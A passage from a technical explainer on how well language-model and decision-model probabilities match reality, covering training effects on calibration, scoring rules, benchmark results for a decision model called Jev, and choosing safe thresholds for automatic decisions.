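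Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument from single tokens to meanings. They prove that a model's probabilities, grouped by meaning, match its success rate if and only if no adjustment of a certain simple kind would reduce its penalty. One such adjustment is "wherever the top answer has 70%, lower it to 60%". The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. Such an adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before it writes its first word, how its own answers will be distributed.

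The researchers tested the explanation in more than 650 evaluations, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those under a billion parameters. In another test, on school mathematics, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted this distribution well.

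This sort of calibration depends on the text. The prompts contained five solved examples, which made a correct answer the likely continuation. A model predicting the careless pupil's next answer could be just as well calibrated about the text while giving the correct answer a low probability.

#### Why later training disturbs them

Developers then train the model to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer, often using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Rewarding right answers pushes probability toward the likeliest answer. If £35.80 is the right refund 60% of the time and £40.80 is right the other 40%, a model that answers £35.80 with probability p and £40.80 otherwise, and gets 1 point for a right answer, earns an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest at p = 1, so a model that learns the best policy will give £35.80 a probability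 near 1, although that answer is right only 60% of the time.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on exam questions and that later training made its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the same change in six open models on MMLU. Later training and the chat format together raised the average gap between probability and success rate by about 16 points, of which the chat format alone accounted for less than 3. The combined increase ranged from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B.

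Researchers don't agree on a single cause of poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example replies with the usual −log p penalty were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained on human preferences. This result fits their theory. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed the problem to instruction tuning and machine-written training data. They also cite findings that the models used to score replies during training give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are right.

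The reward causes this problem, not reinforcement learning itself. If the model above reported a probability p that £35.80 was right, and received log p when it was and log(1 − p) when it wasn't, the best p would again be 0.6. This kind of reward would suit TypeSafe AI's stated goal of honest probabilities for Jev.

Further training can also repair some of the damage. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on made-up requests to draw from mathematical distributions. The models' outputs then followed other requested distributions more closely, including some described in ordinary language. The shop needs a broader skill, because these requests specify the distribution, but nobody tells the shop's model how often its refunds are right.

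### When the model reasons first

Suppose a model writes "15% off £48 leaves £40.80, so the refund is", leaving out a fee it should have included. The next token will almost certainly be "40" or "£", and after "£" it will be "40". The final answer gets a probability near one because the preceding text already determines it, and the same would happen if the reasoning were correct.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. They scored each confidence measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows results for one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with pictures, and the last column is for a version trained to reason.

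| | Answers at once | Told to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by agreement among 10 samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

As the model got better at the problems, the probability of its final answer no longer helped identify wrong answers. Agreement among samples became more useful for this, because separate attempts that fail often give different wrong answers. But on photographs of pets, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, agreement also became less useful.

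To check the cause, the researchers took 3,900 answers to general-knowledge questions about images, blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recalculated the answer's probability. The probability's ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On the mathematics problems, random blanking lowered the score substantially, so the test is less clear there. Long reasoning doesn't explain the high probabilities, since confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer.

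Text-only models behave similarly. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer MMLU questions both directly and after reasoning. Every model gave its chosen option a higher probability after reasoning, and the rise was larger when the option was wrong. The gap between probability and success rate grew for five models but shrank slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy also improved. On the questions where both methods gave the same option, the gap grew for all seven. These models are now old, but the explanation applies to any model that conditions its answer on its own reasoning.

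An answer-only network avoids this distortion. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same contrast in pretrained models, which were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately and poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. That experiment measured confidence as agreement among samples. On school problems this confidence was too low, because the most common answer was almost always right but the samples often disagreed. Agreement can therefore rank answers well even when the percentage is wrong.

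### Answer tokens against the whole text

The probabilities of the reasoning tokens might be more informative than those of the answer tokens, which reveal little after reasoning. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used three sets of school word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Each model wrote out a solution and then a number.

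The researchers averaged the token probabilities over the final answer only and over the whole text, using both the ordinary mean and the geometric mean. The table shows the ordinary mean for two of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate, so 0 is best.

| Model and test | Correct | Error, answer tokens | Error, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
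| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |

Qwen got 19.0% of GSMHard wrong, and its error on the answer tokens is 0.190. The two figures also match on GSM8K. We would see this if the model gave almost every final answer a probability of 1, whether it was right or wrong.

The better of the two whole-text averages had a lower error than the answer tokens did for every model and test. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences that add up over the solution. In Llama's texts on GSM8K, the average token probability tended to rise towards the end when the answer was right and to fall when it was wrong.

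Much of the good result on GSM8K may be luck, because a typical average token probability happened to be close to the models' success rates. Llama's whole-text confidence must have averaged about 0.8 on both tests, although its success rate fell from 82% to 35%. Qwen's stayed near 0.95 while its success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

Length could also explain some of the link between confidence and correctness. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) took 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared solutions to the same problem. A popular score, the lowest confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens, picked the right solution over a wrong one 59% of the time on one test and 63% on the other. Choosing the shorter solution did so 72% and 64% of the time. With the effect of length removed, neither that score nor the plain average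 confidence was better than chance. The study used one small model and calculated confidence from the top 20 candidates at each position instead of the chosen token. Its results are still a reason to check whether length would work as well as a whole-text average.

A bare "35.80" has no reasoning to average over, so none of this helps with it, but two other methods that Ma and colleagues tried could be applied. The first is the true-or-false question. Appending it to the existing text, instead of sending everything again, cut the tokens to process by 88% and did at least as well in 10 of 15 cases. The second switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the answer tokens' probabilities change. On GSMHard, it had the lowest error of any raw score for all five models. However, it needs the weights and several passes. It also had an advantage over the other scores, because the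 researchers used 100 labelled problems for each model and test to choose how much of the network to switch off.

#### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Any of these scores can be corrected using labelled examples. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve from score to success rate, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled problems were often enough for a large improvement. Neither method can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score, so if every answer scores 1, the best correction gives them all the overall success rate.

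A correction fitted in one place can do harm in another. These are calibration errors for Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens after isotonic regression, with corrections fitted to its own results or to those of Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Correction fitted on | Error on GSM8K (0.166 before) | Error on GSMHard (0.622 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same test | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Llama, the other test | 0.355 | 0.413 |
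| Qwen, same test | 0.624 | 0.095 |

On GSMHard, Llama's answers with scores near 1 are right about a third of the time. A correction fitted on GSMHard therefore makes scores far too low on GSM8K, where most such answers are right. The correction fitted on GSM8K does lower the scores on GSMHard, but not by enough.

Applying Qwen's correction to Llama worked well on one test and very badly on the other. Qwen's scores on GSM8K are almost all close to 1, so they are probably little help in interpreting a lower score from Llama. A shop that switches to a new model, or starts selling goods with more complicated discounts, would need to label a new batch of refunds and fit the correction again.

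## How well stated probabilities match the facts

A business that has corrected its model's scores, or pays for a decision model that returns probabilities, still has to check how good those numbers are. It can test for calibration, meaning that the probabilities match how often the answers are right, and for discrimination, meaning that right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. A network can have either quality without the other.

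### Three networks with the same answers

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, gives the formal definition of calibration for a yes/no question:

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

Here p̂ is the probability the model returns, and Y is 1 if the true answer is yes. When a calibrated spam filter gives emails a probability of 0.7, 70% of them are spam.

Suppose three networks give identical answers to 1,000 refund requests and differ only in their confidence. Each correctly answers 90% of the 800 requests about simple orders and 40% of the 200 about complicated ones, so each is right 800 times in total.

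| Network | Confidence, simple orders | Confidence, complicated orders | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.120 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.172 | 0.75 | 0.176 |

Network A is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help find the 200 wrong refunds, because it is the same for the 800 correct ones.

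The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width. They take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − average confidence_b|

For network C this is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.172. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but doesn't use it to choose between methods, because a network like A gets a perfect 0.

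AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For yes/no questions, testers usually compare the probability of "yes" on true and false cases instead. AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so B and C get the same score although C's confidence is far too high.

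The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. With several options, testers often add up the squared differences over all of them. As *StartLux-Decision* (2026) points out, the score splits into three parts, for calibration, resolution and the uncertainty of the outcomes:

Brier = Σ (n_b/N)(confidence_b − success rate_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(success rate_b − overall rate)² + overall rate × (1 − overall rate)

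The last part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three networks. Separating the two kinds of order lowers network B's score by 0.04. It lowers C's score by the same amount, but C's poor calibration adds 0.056, which makes C worse than A.

All of these measures describe groups of answers and don't show how the network reached any one of them. The network that ignores a fee charged on 4% of returns would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every refund a 0.96 probability of being correct, and its ECE would not show that it ignores the fee.

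Molas points out that a model's calibration depends on the data it is used on. Jev returns the same probability for the same request, apart from small random variation, whichever company sends it. Two companies with different customers may therefore find different success rates when Jev returns 0.7. The title is stronger than the argument supports. Jev's probabilities may fit a company's data, but the company can't know that without checking.

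### Training for honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a small decision model, calls a rule proper if the best expected score comes only from stating the true probabilities. Many writers call this "strictly proper". The −log p penalty from pretraining and the Brier score are both proper in this sense.

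Suppose again that £35.80 is the right refund for 60% of requests like the lamp's. A model that gives this amount probability p has an expected Brier penalty of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p². This is lowest, at 0.24, when p is the true frequency of 0.6, and rises to 0.33 at p = 0.9. Without the squares, the rule is improper: the expected penalty becomes 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, which falls from 0.48 at p = 0.6 to 0.40 at p = 1, so the model minimizes its penalty by claiming certainty.

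The two proper scoring rules, log penalty and squared error, treat confident mistakes differently. If a wrong answer's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the log penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the squared error hardly changes. this-that-model-1.0 was trained on a weighted mix of the two.

When developers know the right answer to every training example, they can apply a proper scoring rule directly, as *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) does with synthetic data. But often they see only the result of the option the software chose. If the software sends a complaint to the billing team, the company learns whether that was the right team, but if it was wrong, the company doesn't learn which team was right. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) therefore scores only the probability of the chosen option.

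Reinforcement learning also needs feedback only on the chosen option, but it needs the right reward. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open imitation of Jev's training that samples an option from the model's probabilities and gives it a reward of c − p, where c is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the probability the model gave it.

Suppose the model gives £35.80 a probability of 0.7 and £40.80 a probability of 0.3. Picking £35.80 then gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and picking £40.80 gives 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. Training moves probability towards £40.80 until the split is 0.6 to 0.4, where both averages are zero. A plain reward of 1 for a right answer doesn't balance at that split and pushes the probability of £35.80 towards 1.

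The same holds for any number of options. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in proportion to the reward times ∇log p, where ∇ is the rate of change as the weights vary. Averaged over the options the model might pick, this is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (cₐ − pₐ)²

The last sum is the Brier score, so on average each update lowers it.

*SanSi* (2026) compares this type of reward with ordinary supervised training in three pairs of runs. The reward gave a lower ECE in each pair, 0.076 against 0.093 on average, at about the same accuracy. Laya's developers use another version, which adds random noise to the model's scores and rewards the resulting probabilities by a proper rule. ConfTuner, the method for training language models to state a percentage, also uses a proper rule, a form of the Brier score.

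A proper rule sets the right target, but a network can still miss it, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

#### What TypeSafe has published

Nobody outside TypeSafe AI can tell how closely Jev's training resembles any of this. Almeida gives the method's name and aim, but according to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), the company does not disclose the format of its training examples, its reward function or its loss.

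The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) contradicts this, listing strictly proper scoring rules among the principles TypeSafe has disclosed, along with training only on structured tasks with verifiable outcomes. A proper rule would suit the company's stated aim, but given the conflict, the survey is weak evidence that Jev's training uses one.

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) notes that the company's documentation, which describes the probabilities as "optimized against outcomes", also omits their precision and bounds. In the study's measurements, Jev returned probabilities to two decimal places, so it can't express a 1-in-1,000 chance, however well it was trained.

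### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev 1.13.0 on 37 public datasets, including film reviews, bank messages, exam questions, toxic comments and contract clauses, in more than 200 language varieties. They wrote one request template for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data, then froze it. The requests contained no solved examples. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B answered the same 346,009 requests, each in a single forward pass. On the main measure for each dataset, Jev beat Qwen on 27 datasets, lost on nine and tied on one. It beat Gemma on all 37.

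The researchers calculated expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. They used the probability of the most probable option for multiple-choice questions and the probability of "yes" for yes/no questions.

| Calibration error | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice questions, 22 datasets pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes/no questions, 8 datasets pooled | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
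| Many yes/no questions per text, pooled | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average over 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

The 0.028 error is based on 279,925 answers, but 63% of them come from three datasets. When each of the 22 datasets counts equally, Jev's average error on Choice questions is 0.061, although the median is still 0.028.

The last row is less favorable to Jev than the first. Averaged over datasets, Qwen is as well calibrated as Jev, although nobody trained it as a decision model. A low calibration error is therefore not evidence that a model was specially trained to be well calibrated.

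On 20 of the 22 Choice datasets, Jev's average confidence was higher than its accuracy. Calibration error tended to be larger where accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.83. On Emotion, which asks for the feeling expressed in a short message, Jev's accuracy was 58.5% and its ECE was 0.279. On AfriXNLI, which asks in 18 languages whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 64.0% and its ECE was 0.165.

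Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a network that is right 99% of the time can be overconfident by at most one percentage point on average. Some of the apparent errors on Emotion may also come from wrong labels, since the dataset's labels are based on hashtags. Even so, Jev's confidence was furthest from its accuracy on difficult tasks, where a user most needs a warning.

**Yes/no questions and rare labels.** On single yes/no questions, Jev's probabilities were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 for "yes" when 51.8% of the true answers were yes. Jev was also tested on a small set of 116 messages, some of which were attempts to hijack an AI system. Every message it gave an attack probability of at least 0.5 was an attack, but it gave half of the attacks less than 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.982, so it ranked attacks above other messages very well, and only the level of the probabilities was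 wrong.

The opposite happened when the researchers asked many yes/no questions about one text, such as whether it expressed each of 28 emotions. Only 4.1% of the correct answers were yes, but Jev's average probability for yes was 0.209. TypeSafe AI says that Jev evaluates each question separately, so its answer about anger can't depend on whether the text expresses joy, or on the fact that most texts express only one or two emotions. Answering 0.041 every time would have given almost no pooled calibration error, but Jev's answers were much more useful for ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.873 over the 28 emotions.

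**Languages.** On Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties, Jev answered 97.2% of the English questions correctly. The median over all varieties was 91.1%, but ten fell below 70%, and Nigerian Fulfulde was at 37.4%. On SIB-200, which asks for one of seven topics, guessing would get 14%. Jev's accuracy ranged from about 92% in the best languages to 19.6% in Santali. The ECE for Belebele is only 0.015, but it combines all 122 varieties, so it would be unsafe to rely on it for Fulfulde.

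Confidence helped to find the wrong answers. When the researchers kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, Jev's accuracy on Banking77 was 96.3%, compared with 79.7% for all its answers. On SIB-200 it was 98.2% instead of 81.5%, and on ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky inference questions, it was 86.9% instead of 73.9%. On Emotion it rose from 58.5% to 73.3%, so more than a quarter of the answers they kept were still wrong. Qwen did about as well on its most confident half, with 94.5% on Banking77 and 88.0% on ANLI, but Gemma reached only 63.2% on ANLI.

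**Sequences of decisions.** Deußer and colleagues also had Jev choose every move in five simple games. In Blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best move, Jev was right in 99.9% of the 3,167 decisions to which it gave a probability of at least 0.9. When the probability was below 0.6, it was right in 72.7% of decisions.

In FrozenLake, a player has to cross slippery ice without sliding into a hole. Jev's average confidence was 0.70 on good moves and 0.69 on bad ones, so its confidence was no help in telling them apart. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, its average confidence was 0.43, while it agreed with an expert program on 17.9% of steps. The expert searches in a fixed order, so some of the moves that differed from the expert's may have been reasonable.

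### Tests that give a different picture

All 37 datasets are public, and some may have been in Jev's training data, as Deußer and colleagues suspect for MMLU. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Typedbench* by generating new questions, each containing a rule that determines the answer. In one question, the answer is the priority of a support ticket, calculated by starting from the urgency of the issue and adding one point if the customer is angry and one if the customer is on the enterprise plan.

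The researchers also allowed for chance. A perfectly calibrated network that gives 20 answers at 0.8 confidence will get 16 right on average, but it will sometimes get 14 or 18, a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. To estimate the error that chance alone would produce, they kept each model's confidences, randomly drew right and wrong outcomes at those probabilities 200 times, and used the average expected calibration error (ECE) as a noise floor. Almost every model and question had an error above this floor, often several times above it.

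Jev's probabilities were too low on every question in the main part of the benchmark but usually too high on the public Choice datasets. Both findings can be correct, because Jev did well on most of the generated questions, which leaves more room for its confidence to be too low than too high.

A variant of the priority question gave a more worrying result. The researchers removed the line with the customer's plan, so two priority levels fitted the ticket equally well. Jev still gave its top level a probability of 0.89 on average, although the ticket justified no more than about 0.5. The Kev models, open imitations of Jev, split their probability between the two levels. Measuring calibration on complete tickets would not have revealed Jev's overconfidence.

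Jev's accuracy also varied by up to 24 points across wordings of the priority rule that had the same meaning. A company that measures calibration with one wording therefore has to measure it again after editing the question.

Probabilities that are too low can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that missing a phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probabilities are right, the best policy is to flag every email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher phishing probability than that, and so too low a probability of being legitimate. As a result, the policy flagged 498 of the 500 emails in the test.

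A single average can also hide errors in part of the confidence range. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) used part of Banking77, a dataset on which Deußer and colleagues had found an ECE of 0.087. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44%.

#### When the true probability is known

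Most tests can only compare a stated probability with outcomes. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) built 365 questions about events with exact probabilities. Each request gives the probability outright, as counts, or as a problem in probability theory. Jev's answers were off by an average of 0.082 on plain yes/no questions and 0.236 when the same questions offered a choice between "True" and "False".

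Deußer and colleagues found the opposite order, with lower error on Choice questions, but the two tests measure different things. A model can pick the right option as often as its confidence suggests and still be poor at reporting a probability given in the text. In Porcedda's test, Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability whenever the event was more likely than not.

Porcedda suggests that Jev also gives some probability to a hidden third answer, "uncertain", then drops that answer and rescales the other two. Correcting for this cut the average error from 0.236 to 0.120. But Porcedda fitted the correction to the same problems used to measure the error, so it needs testing on others. A good fit also doesn't show that Jev works this way.

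#### Other fields and a newer version

Results can differ between tasks even within one medical specialty. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Jev's probabilities were close to its success rate on examination questions but too high on patient descriptions. The paper included only 52 patient descriptions, so the second result is imprecise.

*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested the newer Jev 1.14 on questions about images. On a held-out set of 72,811 Choice questions, Jev's average ECE was 0.026, the lowest of five models; Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.048. The researchers then fitted a temperature to lower the log penalty, which fell from 0.476 to 0.445, but Jev's ECE rose to 0.063. Improving a proper score can therefore make calibration worse, so anyone who corrects a model's probabilities should check both.

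### Whether related answers fit together

Suppose a shop asks a decision model two separate questions about the same return. The model gives a probability of 0.7 that the customer owes the fee and 0.6 that the customer is exempt from it. If the shop acts on any probability above 0.5, it will both charge and waive the fee. The two probabilities can't both be right, because they should add up to 1. Probabilities that obey such rules are called coherent.

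*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this on Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, using 100 sentence pairs and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels. For the sentence pairs, the labels are entailment (the second sentence must be true if the first is), contradiction (it must be false) and neutral. Every question defined the labels and stated that exactly one applies.

For each label, the researchers asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked once which label applies, for a total of ten questions per item. The 160 items gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. If s is the probability of the statement and n that of its negation, the violation is |s + n − 1|, which is 0.3 for the shop's two answers.

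Li and colleagues read Qwen's probabilities in two ways. The first-token readout took the probabilities Qwen gave to "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. In the other, Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers.

| 480 pairs | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Violation above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
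| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

With the first-token readout, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. It gave "the label is entailment" 0.11 on average and "the label is not entailment" 0.42, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. The probabilities it wrote out summed to more than 1, so the incoherence depends partly on how a tester extracts the probabilities.

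Jev did better on average, but its probabilities aren't coherent either. Its answers vary slightly when the same request is repeated, but this variation would produce a violation of only 0.013. When asked about the three labels separately, Jev gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. In a Choice question, the probabilities sum to 1 automatically. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats.

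On the 253 pairs where both models gave the statement similar probabilities, Jev's violation was 0.028 and that of Qwen's first-token readout was 0.257. Restricting the comparison to these pairs matters because a model that answers near 0 or 1 has less room to be incoherent, which could otherwise have favoured Jev. Jev's violations were larger when it was unsure, averaging 0.142 when the statement's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when it was within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

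The probability that a label applies and the probability that it doesn't must sum to 1, whichever is true. A company can therefore check whether a network's probabilities do so on its own data, before anyone has marked the answers.

The checks can reveal some calibration errors. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so one third of the single-label statements are true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.380, which is too high whatever the right labels are. Measuring calibration can miss incoherence, because it involves averaging over many items, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

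Li and colleagues report that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, answers to separate questions may not satisfy such identities. The company says a Choice question is for comparing the listed options, whereas a yes/no question is for assessing one statement on its own. That is a fair point about loosely worded questions, but every question in this test spelled out the three labels, so the identities follow from the text. Either way, a company that needs probabilities over a fixed list should ask one Choice question rather than a yes/no question for each option.

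The study covers one version of Jev, one language model with its reasoning switched off, and one wording of each negation. Some of the incoherence may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060, about as much as its average violation. *Typedbench* also found that the wording of a negation matters. Jev handled negated questions about whether a customer was angry, but its accuracy on phishing emails fell by 23 points when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

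Coherent probabilities can also be uninformative. A model that gave 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation, regardless of the item, would pass all of Li and colleagues' checks.

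## Setting a threshold for acting on a probability

Companies that use a network's probabilities usually want to act on some answers without a person checking them, and they commonly do this with a threshold rule. For example, a shop might pay a refund automatically when the network gives the answer "refund" a probability at or above a set value, and refer all other cases to a clerk or a larger model. This can work even with poorly calibrated probabilities, as long as right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones and the shop chooses the threshold carefully.

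### The rule and its two measures

The shop chooses a target, such as getting 95% of automatic refunds right. A clerk works out the correct amount for a random sample of past requests, and the shop runs the network on the same requests. It uses the results to pick a probability threshold. From then on, it acts on answers whose probability is at or above the threshold and refers the others.

Two numbers describe the result. With C for the confidence in an answer and t for the threshold, they are

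coverage = P(C ≥ t)

error rate among accepted answers = P(wrong | C ≥ t)

Suppose 400 of 600 answers reach the threshold and 12 of those are wrong. Coverage is 67% and the error rate is 3%. Errors among the other 200 answers don't count, because the clerk handles those requests. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the error rate "selective risk" and aims for as much coverage as possible while keeping that risk below a chosen limit.

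If the other requests go to a larger model instead of a clerk, an error may mean only a disagreement with that model. *CascadeFilter* (2026) guarantees a level of agreement with the larger model's answers, so an answer counts as correct when both models make the same mistake.

The threshold should apply to the probability of the top answer, not to Jev's rescaled "confidence", because a confidence of 0.8 means a probability of 0.9 when there are two options but 0.82 when there are ten.

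If the probabilities are calibrated, a company can calculate a threshold from its costs, as in the phishing example. If a review costs £1 and a wrong refund costs £10, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Brom tried the same cost ratio on the multilingual version of Laya, and the threshold of 0.9 led to an average cost per request of 0.99 times the cost of a review. Correcting the probabilities with a fitted temperature reduced that to 0.79 times.

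### Why the best-looking threshold falls short

This table uses invented data for 600 labelled refunds. The last column gives the chance of seeing so few errors if the true accuracy above that threshold were 95%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Accuracy on the sample | Chance if truly 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 1 | 99.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 98.0% | 0.007 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 12 | 97.0% | 0.036 |
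| 0.80 | 500 | 22 | 95.6% | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 550 | 27 | 95.1% | 0.51 |

A threshold of 0.70 meets the target on the sample and leaves only 50 refunds for the clerk. But a threshold chosen for these reasons has a sample accuracy just above the target, and its true accuracy is about as likely to be below that figure as above it. Brom argues that it will therefore miss the target on new data about half the time.

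Trying several thresholds makes this worse, because each one gives the shop another chance of a lucky result. If the true accuracy above a threshold is 94%, a sample of 500 accepted answers will still show 95% or better about one time in five.

### Asking for a margin

The remedy is to accept a threshold only if its record would be unlikely at an accuracy no better than the target. With n accepted answers, c of them right, and a target accuracy of α, the chance of a record at least this good is

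p = Σ C(n, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from c to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If p is at most 0.05, the shop can claim the target with 95% confidence.

When there are no errors, the sum reduces to αⁿ. For a 95% target, 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, so the shop needs 59 accepted answers, all correct. One error raises the number to 93. For a 99% target, the shop needs about five times as many answers.

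| Errors among the accepted answers | Answers needed for 95% | Answers needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers include only the answers above the threshold. With coverage of two thirds, the shop would have to label about 89 requests to get 59 accepted answers.

The same test gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the lowest accuracy that the record doesn't rule out. The bound is about 93.3% for the threshold of 0.70, where 523 of 550 answers were right, and 95.2% for the threshold of 0.90, so the shop can claim 95% accuracy at 0.90 but not at 0.70.

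That calculation assumes the shop tests only one threshold. The shop could allow for several by making each test stricter, but with 20 thresholds each would have to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and even a perfect record would need 117 answers instead of 59. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs fewer answers. The shop fixes its list of thresholds before looking at the labels, tests them from the strictest to the loosest, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, so each test can stay at 0.05.

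In the invented record, the tests at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and the one at 0.80 fails, so the shop uses 0.90. It refers 200 refunds instead of 50 to the clerk.

In this guarantee, the first 95% is the target accuracy among accepted answers. The second 95% accounts for chance in drawing the sample. If many shops each drew their own sample and followed the procedure, at most 5% of them would end up with a threshold whose true accuracy was below the target.

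The procedure depends only on the order of the confidences, so the overconfident network C from the earlier comparison would get the same coverage as network B.

### Tests with the answers known

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compares three ways of setting a threshold when no person is available to handle uncertain cases. In the moderation tests, for example, the software either allows or blocks each prompt, and the error rate is the share of allowed prompts that are harmful. The comparison covers six datasets, 47 model-dataset pairs, and six limits on the error rate from 5% to 50%.

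| How the threshold was set | Settings with a measurable result | Error rate over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the probability at face value | 250 | 42.0% |
| Best threshold on the sample | 209 | 51.7% |
| Learn then Test, at 90% confidence | 153 | 7.8% |

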